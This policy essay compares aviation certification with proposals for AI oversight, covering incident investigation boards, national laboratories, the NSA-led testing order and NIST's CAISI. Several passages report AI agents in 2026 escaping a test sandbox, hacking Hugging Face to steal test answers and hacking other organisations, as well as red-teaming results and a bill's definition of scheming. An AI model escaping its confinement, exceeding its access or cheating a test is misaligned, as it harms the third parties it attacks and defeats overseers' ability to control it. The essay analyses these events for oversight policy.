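The 737 MAX was the twelfth version of a 1960s aircraft, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) points out. Boeing therefore applied to amend its existing type certificate, and the FAA looked mainly at what was new. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor.

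The FAA kept most of the certification plans at first and handed more of them to Boeing's unit as the work went on. By late 2016 the unit was responsible for 79 of the 91 plans. The work it took over included approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

Several facts then did not reach the officials who needed them. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

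- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this. The investigators found no sign that any of them told the agency.
- In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed with the idea.
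- In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew. The FAA group that set pilot training did not, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

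The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed 13 minutes after take-off with 189 people aboard, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). That December the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346.

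The committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had been milder in January 2020, concluding that the certification system as a whole was effective and that delegation was a necessary part of it. Both conclusions can be right, since delegation had coexisted with a very good safety record for decades. It failed when the company's representatives answered to its managers and the FAA no longer knew enough to ask about the dangerous part.

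### The 2020 reform and what followed

Congress kept delegation but rewrote its rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's delegated certification unit. It may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input. Supervisors may not legally pressure unit members.

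The results so far are mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The fault was in production rather than design, but the NTSB concluded in 2025 that weak FAA oversight had contributed. An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made it harder to retaliate against the unit's members, though managers could still use pay and furlough rankings against them. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective.

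In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who did certification work on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the colleague thought it did not meet the standards. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. That arrangement at least lets the agency compare Boeing's work with its own.

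For AI, who employs the checkers and what they must report matter more than who the checkers are. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would be outside companies, an improvement on Boeing's in-house unit, but the developer would still hire them.

### Who investigated the AI agents that escaped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safety filters and confined the AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available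 to the public.

Hugging Face detected the attack, contacted the FBI and disclosed the breach on July 16, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI came forward on July 21. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings: one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, and another found related activity on June 27.

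OpenAI investigated itself with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and also invited in two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. The nonprofits' three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and covered events from June 26 to July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation.

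The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had worked together through the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But the board had more than a million entries, so they relied on an OpenAI model to read much of the material, and that model had taken part in the incident. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the agents. They received much fuller data only near the end of the investigation, and it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened.

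The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* replied that OpenAI could still withdraw access if it disliked the result, and that no other industry would call this independent. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but it seems too harsh on the investigators, whose 91-page analysis was more than twice as long as OpenAI's own report, by the page counts in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

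OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the breach met all these conditions, and an official would need to investigate to find out.

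Other cases soon became public. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed one hack by its own. Google confirmed three only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it.

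UK AISI had its own incident, Scientific American reported. It had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and some agents went beyond their instructions while no purpose-built system was being used to monitor them in real time. A government body that tests dangerous models can therefore become a party to an accident, which is a good reason to keep investigation out of CAISI as well as out of a regulator.

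### Proposals for an AI investigator and a reporting system

In September 2026 Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB, in an article that Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes at length. They argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine such incidents. The investigator could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open a case only when clear triggers were met, limit its inquiry to the incident and keep confidential information secure.

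According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says the investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. The most thorough investigations would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

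*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead have one agency both regulate and investigate. Developers would notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate containment, investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its security. This would avoid the long wait that followed the Washington collision, and speed matters because a flaw in one company's systems may exist in another's. The drawback is that the agency would have to judge whether its own earlier orders were adequate. A sensible compromise is to let the regulator handle containment and urgent fixes while a separate board establishes the cause.

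The United States has tried something like an NTSB for cybersecurity. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 and placed it in the Department of Homeland Security. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies, but its blunt 2024 report on a breach at Microsoft called the company's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. A bipartisan bill from November 2026 would create a board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by statute would be harder to dismiss than one created by executive order.

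More bills address incident reporting than investigation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. The department would have to notify Congress of the worst incidents within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act's reporting requirement is broader than those in state laws. Three of its four triggers apply even if no harm has occurred, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, and the loss-of-control trigger would probably cover the Hugging Face breach.

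Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who receives the reports also writes the rules. Pilots would not use an arrangement like that in 1975. Compulsory reports, which aviation also has, are different because a company that hides a serious breach risks a penalty. But a law can only compel reports of events it defines in advance. An engineer who notices something odd in a training run needs somewhere else to report it. A science body without enforcement powers, such as NIST, could receive those reports, as NASA does in aviation, but it would lose that advantage if Congress made it a regulator.

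Companies also worry about lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer, a critic, warns that reports could invite litigation. Jeanmarie, of the nonprofit The Future Society, replies that a company that took part in safety monitoring could show a court it had acted reasonably. Both aviation systems address this worry with legal protections, and Congress could add similar protections to AI reporting without shielding a company from liability for the harm itself.

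### Where aviation is a poor guide

An airliner's design changes slowly, and the FAA must approve important changes. An AI developer can retrain a model, alter its safeguards or connect it to new tools within weeks, and each change may affect how the model behaves. A certificate issued in March is therefore limited evidence of how the product behaves in June. It would be more useful for a regulator to approve the developer's process for testing and containing models, and to check repeatedly that the developer follows it.

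Aviation certification also happens before an aircraft carries passengers. A similar check just before an AI model's release would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed between July 21 and August 4 all occurred in evaluations, with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. It also warns that their causes were quite different, and that treating them as one problem would lead to the wrong fixes.

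The NTSB learned how to investigate accidents by working on thousands of crashes. AI has had few accidents with grave harm but a very large number of smaller incidents. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of them, according to Axios reporting quoted by Parekh (2026). No board could investigate them all, so most belong in a reporting system where analysts can look for patterns, and only a handful should get full investigations. A new board could then start far smaller than the NTSB, which requested $145 million and 445 staff for 2026.

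The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major case, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. An AI board would therefore have to publish early findings within weeks. If the developer preserves the model and the environment it ran in, investigators can rerun the incident many times, changing one condition at a time, which crash investigators can't do with the same aircraft. OpenAI has deactivated and quarantined the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a future board would need the legal power to preserve such a model and to run it.

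## Placing the work in national research laboratories

Rerunning a dangerous AI model requires secure computers and staff with security clearances. The US government already pays for both at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 draft bill. Several proposals would give laboratories like these part of the AI safety mission, and one would build a new laboratory for it.

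### How a contractor-run laboratory works

The government usually owns a national laboratory's land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, the employer is UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research nonprofit Battelle. When the Department of Energy gives the contract to a new contractor, most of the staff stay and change employers, as happened at Los Alamos in 2018.

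Because these scientists aren't civil servants, the laboratory can hire and pay them outside the federal hiring process and salary scales. The department still reviews their pay, since it reimburses the contractor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* treats this flexibility as the main attraction of the model. Federal rules slow recruitment, and the government finds it especially hard to employ researchers who own shares in AI companies. A laboratory can't match the best industry salaries either, but the Federation thinks the freedom to publish and work on important problems would attract some people anyway. It points out that many top industry researchers have looked for university posts at much lower pay.

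In principle, the sponsoring agency decides what it wants to know and lets the laboratory choose the method. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs, works this way. After the National Academies recommended in 2011 that NASA begin a mission to bring samples back from Mars, NASA decided on a new rover and told the laboratory to build and operate it. An agency sponsoring AI safety work might ask whether a new model would help an amateur make a radiological weapon, and leave the laboratory to design the test.

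In practice, sponsors interfere more than that. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to new complaints about micromanagement. Other critics worry that agencies renew these contracts without seriously comparing alternatives, and that laboratories drift into work outside their missions. Other agencies also have to go through the sponsor. If the Commerce Department wanted tests from Oak Ridge, it would need the Energy Department's consent as well as the money.

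The laboratories' rarest asset is staff who are legally allowed to know how nuclear weapons work. Many of the staff at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia hold clearances for weapons design information and work on networks built to protect it. They can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb component is correct, which an engineer at an AI company usually can't.

The supercomputers are less important for this purpose. In 2024 the laboratories ran four of the world's ten fastest, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with NIST, but testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. The Federation puts the cost of computing for evaluation research at millions of dollars a year, and the cost of creating an industry-scale model at tens or hundreds of millions. A tester mostly needs a classified computer that can run a company's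 model without exposing the company's secrets or the government's.

### What the laboratories have done on AI risk

In the best-known project, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began trying in April 2024 to make Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet reveal dangerous nuclear information. This kind of deliberate attack is called red teaming. Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

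After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation concerned weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on the classifier that August.

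Testing the classifier was difficult because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results to check. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use, by contrast, almost every conversation is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would matter, and a few hundred prompts are too few to rule out such a rate.

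Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged conversations by Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

Neither side could have built this alone, which makes it the best evidence for giving the laboratories a role. It is weaker evidence that the laboratories could act as a check on a company. Anthropic volunteered for the tests, decided what to deploy and wrote the main public account, which omits what the NNSA's testers got Claude to produce.

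Other laboratory work is closer to ordinary cybersecurity. Oak Ridge has a Center for AI Security Research, whose staff use a tool called Lantern to study attacks on AI models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. The U.S. Department of Energy also offers the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where electric utilities, their suppliers and others can upload a model and attack it. The testbed measures how easily an attacker can manipulate the model or make it leak information, and the department says users can then compare models directly. This would help a grid operator choose between two products, but the testbed isn't designed to find out whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

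The Energy and Commerce departments agreed in the summer of 2024 on who would test what. Under their memorandum, the Energy Department leads the tests for nuclear and radiological threats and also runs its own chemical and biological tests, some of them classified. Commerce, through what is now CAISI, leads unclassified testing on a wider list of dangers, including cyberattacks, models acting on their own and loss of control. Commerce also negotiates with the companies for access to models on behalf of both departments. Laboratory staff take part at the Energy Department's direction and within the terms of their contracts.

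The division is sensible, but the agreement is weak. It creates no binding obligations, transfers no money between the departments and lets either side leave with 30 days' notice. The Energy Department promises only its "best effort" when Commerce asks for time on the department's computers. The agreement runs for five years and rests on ordinary statutes, so it did not automatically end when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025. A related group, the TRAINS Taskforce, brought ten national laboratories together with other agencies to test models for national security risks. CAISI's predecessor chaired it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

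Senator Ben Ray Luján's TEST AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have put a similar partnership into law by having NIST and the Energy Department set up shared testbeds. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 as S. 2938, goes much further than these partnerships. It defines the systems it covers by the common threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The Energy Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. This requirement protects companies by preventing the department from widening its own reach. It could also soon leave the threshold out of date, since developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

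A covered developer must take part in the department's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department could ask for details of a system's architecture and training as well as its code, data and weights. A developer that withheld any of this would face the daily fine even if it had no plans to release the system.

The U.S. Senate bill bars developers from deploying a system until they have complied. It defines "deploy" as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, including by releasing an open-source model, so a company could keep using an unreleased model internally without breaking the ban. But the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a large training run, so the duty to participate could begin long before a release. That matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

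The programme would offer "standardized and classified" testing, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or foreign states. It would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets, which would be unusual subjects for a weapons laboratory to assess. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found.

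The department would have 360 days from the bill's enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The department must also say in the plan whether a new office or a new agency should take over. Separately, the programme must draw up options for responding to superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The department would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

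The sponsors' approach makes sense because Congress doesn't yet know what a good licensing rule would look like. Under the bill, the same people would first collect evidence and then suggest a rule. The seven-year limit suggests that the sponsors saw the Energy Department as a temporary home for the work.

The department would have a regulator's power from the first day without a regulator's procedures. A developer complies only while it gives the department whatever is "necessary to carry out the program", and the bill doesn't say who decides what is necessary or when the requests must end. An official who disliked a model could keep asking for more. The bill sets no time limit for a review and gives companies no way to appeal.

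The Energy Department has some experience regulating, because it sets efficiency standards for household appliances. But those standards go through public comment and companies can challenge them in court, while most of the department's laboratories have never regulated anyone. A scientist whose report can delay a product worth billions of dollars also has a different relationship with the company's engineers than one who came to help. Congress could fix much of this by setting a deadline for each review, listing what the department may demand and requiring it to give reasons. The Senate has not passed the bill, so its sponsors could make these changes when they reintroduce it.

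### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration chose a security agency instead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of June 2, deals mainly with cybersecurity. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified benchmarks for how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models reach the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

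Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The government also helps choose the partners. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

There is a good case for the NSA. Its staff know which attacks work against well-defended networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. Publishing the threshold might also help a developer train a model to score just below it. But the arrangement puts a lot of trust in one official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The NSA's staff also break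 into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so they may want to use the software flaws a model finds, while the model's other users would want them fixed.

The executive order gives the Energy Department no named part in the testing, but a presidential memorandum issued three days later, NSPM-11, gives the Energy Secretary a role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs the Secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The report also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join.

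The administration settled the voluntary framework with leading AI companies in early August but, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), still hadn't published it on October 13. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined those terms. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, where even the developer's employees would have limited access.

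The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. OpenAI agreed to the delay, and the Center firmly opposes this administration, but it is hard to believe that the company felt free to refuse. So in the summer of 2026 the United States had something close to licensing, without published criteria or a way to appeal. Representative Trahan argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

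The Federation suggests a smaller change, in which the Defense Department would name some of its own FFRDCs as independent assessors of frontier models. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They would assess developers' models for government agencies, which would still make the final decision. Federal approval of cloud services already works this way, with an outside assessor testing the service and an agency deciding whether to authorise it. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

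These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and the limits on their outside work mean that they don't depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors one of the proposed candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The assessors would therefore be independent of the developers but not very independent of the NSA, whose judgement they are supposed to check. An Energy Department laboratory might be better placed to disagree with the NSA, because its budget comes from elsewhere.

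### A new laboratory under the Commerce Department

The Federation's other proposal is a National AI Laboratory, a new FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department. Its staff would study how to measure what models can do, evaluate new models regularly, look for security flaws and help to write international standards. CAISI would stay inside the government and oversee the laboratory, and the two would exchange staff.

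The Federation describes a prototype with dozens of staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full version, which it compares to the Software Engineering Institute. The institute has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, almost nine times CAISI's funding.

To create a new laboratory, Commerce would have to show under federal procurement rules that no existing source can meet its needs. The Federation thinks the existing FFRDCs leave a gap, because the Software Engineering Institute works for the military and laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI to speed up science. Commerce would also have to show that, like the NRC, it has enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so a new laboratory would be a poor reason to shrink CAISI.

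Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department's only FFRDC, which works on cybersecurity, took 17 months from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. Developers would release several generations of models in that time, so the government couldn't rely on the new laboratory alone for testing at first.

A larger weakness is the laboratory's mission. The Federation presents the laboratory partly as a way to promote American AI exports, and would have the laboratory's experts support trade negotiations as well as security testing. It argues that buyers abroad will put more trust in American products tested by a credible body. This works well for standards and most test results, but less well when the laboratory finds a serious flaw in a leading American model just as its sponsor is trying to sell that model overseas. By Carrigan's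 test, Congress would do better to leave export promotion out of the laboratory's mission and let trade officials read its published work.

### Partners, customers and promoters

A stronger complaint against the Energy Department's laboratories is that they already work closely with the companies they would be testing. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 for laboratories and industry to build AI models together. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant, in what Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes as a partnership. The laboratories also buy large numbers of chips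 from Nvidia and AMD.

These ties can create conflicts of interest without making anyone dishonest. A scientist whose project depends on a company's next model has a reason to want that model on time, and a laboratory director may not want to annoy a valued partner. The AEC's laboratories were in a similar position when the head of reactor development controlled their money.

The Energy Department also promotes AI as a matter of policy. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a national programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The following month the department signed agreements with 24 organisations to support it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A March 2026 presentation by the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) gives an example of the programme's intended results. An AI model assessed about 43,000 possible power grid failures in five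 minutes, compared with 30 for a conventional program on the same chip. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has compared the department's work with AI companies to the Manhattan Project and called AI development a race, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

ExecutiveGov reports that the Mjölnir testbed, part of the department's safety work, also advances the Genesis Mission. The 2024 draft bill explicitly proposed a single programme to develop frontier AI and evaluate its risks, with funding of $2.4 billion a year for five years.

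Defenders of the laboratories can fairly argue that people who use frontier models every day learn how they fail, and that a tester kept away from the industry would soon fall behind. The Genesis Mission's goal is better science, which doesn't require any particular company to succeed. Moving the work to Commerce wouldn't avoid the problem either, since NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

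The conflict seems manageable for research and for tests that another agency orders, but not for deciding whether a model may be released. A laboratory that tells CAISI a model gives good advice on enriching uranium doesn't have to defend a release decision or deal with the company. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary would be holding back a model that the department's own scientists might be waiting to use. Congress could reduce the conflict by having a separate body order and pay for the tests, as it did for nuclear research in 1974.

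Close partnerships carry a security risk too. CSIS warns that foreign hackers who want a company's model might attack computers the company shares with a nuclear laboratory. American officials could mistake ordinary commercial spying for an attempt to probe nuclear systems, and respond far more harshly. But the weights of a frontier model are probably safer in a weapons laboratory than in most offices, so the risk is a reason to separate networks carefully more than to keep models out.

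Secrecy is harder to solve. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce staff can learn the results of classified tests only if they hold the right clearance and need to know them. S. 2938 would require reports to developers and to Congress, but it wouldn't require the department to publish any test results. Outside scientists can't correct a test they have never seen, and a company that does badly can't easily show that the questions were at fault. The public would have to trust the testers, as the AEC asked it to in 1971.

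Officials can still publish more than they usually do. NNSA's list of warning signs shows that weapons experts can turn classified knowledge into something a company may use. A laboratory could similarly publish its general method, the version of the model it tested and a graded result, while keeping the questions secret. Cleared experts from another laboratory could check the details. S. 2938 asks for a version of this, with classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible".

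The last objection is that weapons expertise covers only part of the danger. The laboratories are unmatched on nuclear questions, and strong on chemistry, biology and the protection of power grids. They have much less experience studying whether a model will deceive its developer or escape from a test, which were the issues in the incidents of 2026. Most people who have worked on those problems are at AI companies, small nonprofits or bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. The laboratories could hire some of them, and Oak Ridge's centre is a start, but they would be competing with everyone else for the same few people.

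*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a role that suits the laboratories' strengths. They would work with NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to publish, within six months, a common scale of AI hazards modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Separate federal examiners based inside the companies would then check whether each developer's safeguards matched the hazard level of its models. The laboratories would need a guaranteed budget for this work, and the 2024 agreement did not give them one.

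## Placing the work in a standards body

A weapons scientist can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb component is correct, but turning thousands of answers into a score that other people can repeat and trust takes a different skill. NIST specialises in that skill. Congress founded the agency in 1901, when American manufacturers often had to send instruments abroad for calibration. Its staff now keep official time, calibrate equipment, accredit testing laboratories and sell reference materials, such as peanut butter whose contents NIST has measured very precisely. A food laboratory can test the peanut butter and compare its result with NIST's to check whether its own equipment works.

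AI testing does not yet have dependable standard methods. Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores because they give the model different instructions, tools or time to think. A government that wants to act on test results first needs someone to settle how the tests are run.

### How NIST makes a standard, and why companies use it

NIST usually begins by collecting what people already know. For the 2026 edition of its guide to attacks on AI systems, staff reviewed the research literature, consulted experts and did their own research, according to a November bulletin (NIST, 2026). They then published a draft for public comment until December 18. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without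 it, and "SI" is the agency's new abbreviation for AI.

This process is thorough but slow. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on how to handle AI incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the workshop and before NIST published its account of the discussion in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists an update of NIST's incident guidelines as future work.

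Companies don't have to follow NIST's standards and guidance, but many do. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers around the world to propose a new encryption standard. They submitted 15 serious candidates and spent the next few years trying to break one another's designs. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000. Federal agencies had to use the new standard for sensitive data, while banks, phone makers and foreign companies adopted it by choice, largely because they had watched the contest. Voluntary guidance can also gain legal weight later. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it has substantially complied with NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI.

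As Langevin (2024) notes in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*, standards are easier to update than laws and can go into more technical detail, but only a law makes compliance mandatory.

Companies have further reasons to let CAISI test their models. The testing is free and sometimes very good. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, which an attacker could have combined with another trick to take over the session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI can also draw on the government's knowledge of weapons. And it has an agreement to support AI evaluation when the General Services Administration buys models for federal staff, so a developer that wants government customers has a reason to get to know CAISI's testers.

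Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and companies, told FedScoop that it could write good evaluations and that the government understood the risks. The government chose chemistry as the first subject, and together they produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about techniques that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best model answered about 67 percent of the questions accurately, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

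Scale kept the questions from the models' developers so that nobody could train a model on them. That is good practice, but Scale has its own interests. It wants to build many more such tests, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reported. OpenAI may respect CAISI's work, but a company might also prefer a well-funded tester that can't punish it to a regulator that can.

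### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at NIST after President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in November, and tests of OpenAI's o1 in December.

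President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and in 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The change was more visible in its publications. Since the renaming, the evaluations of particular models on NIST's publications page have concerned Chinese systems, with American models included for comparison.

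CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its agreements. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has led the center since.

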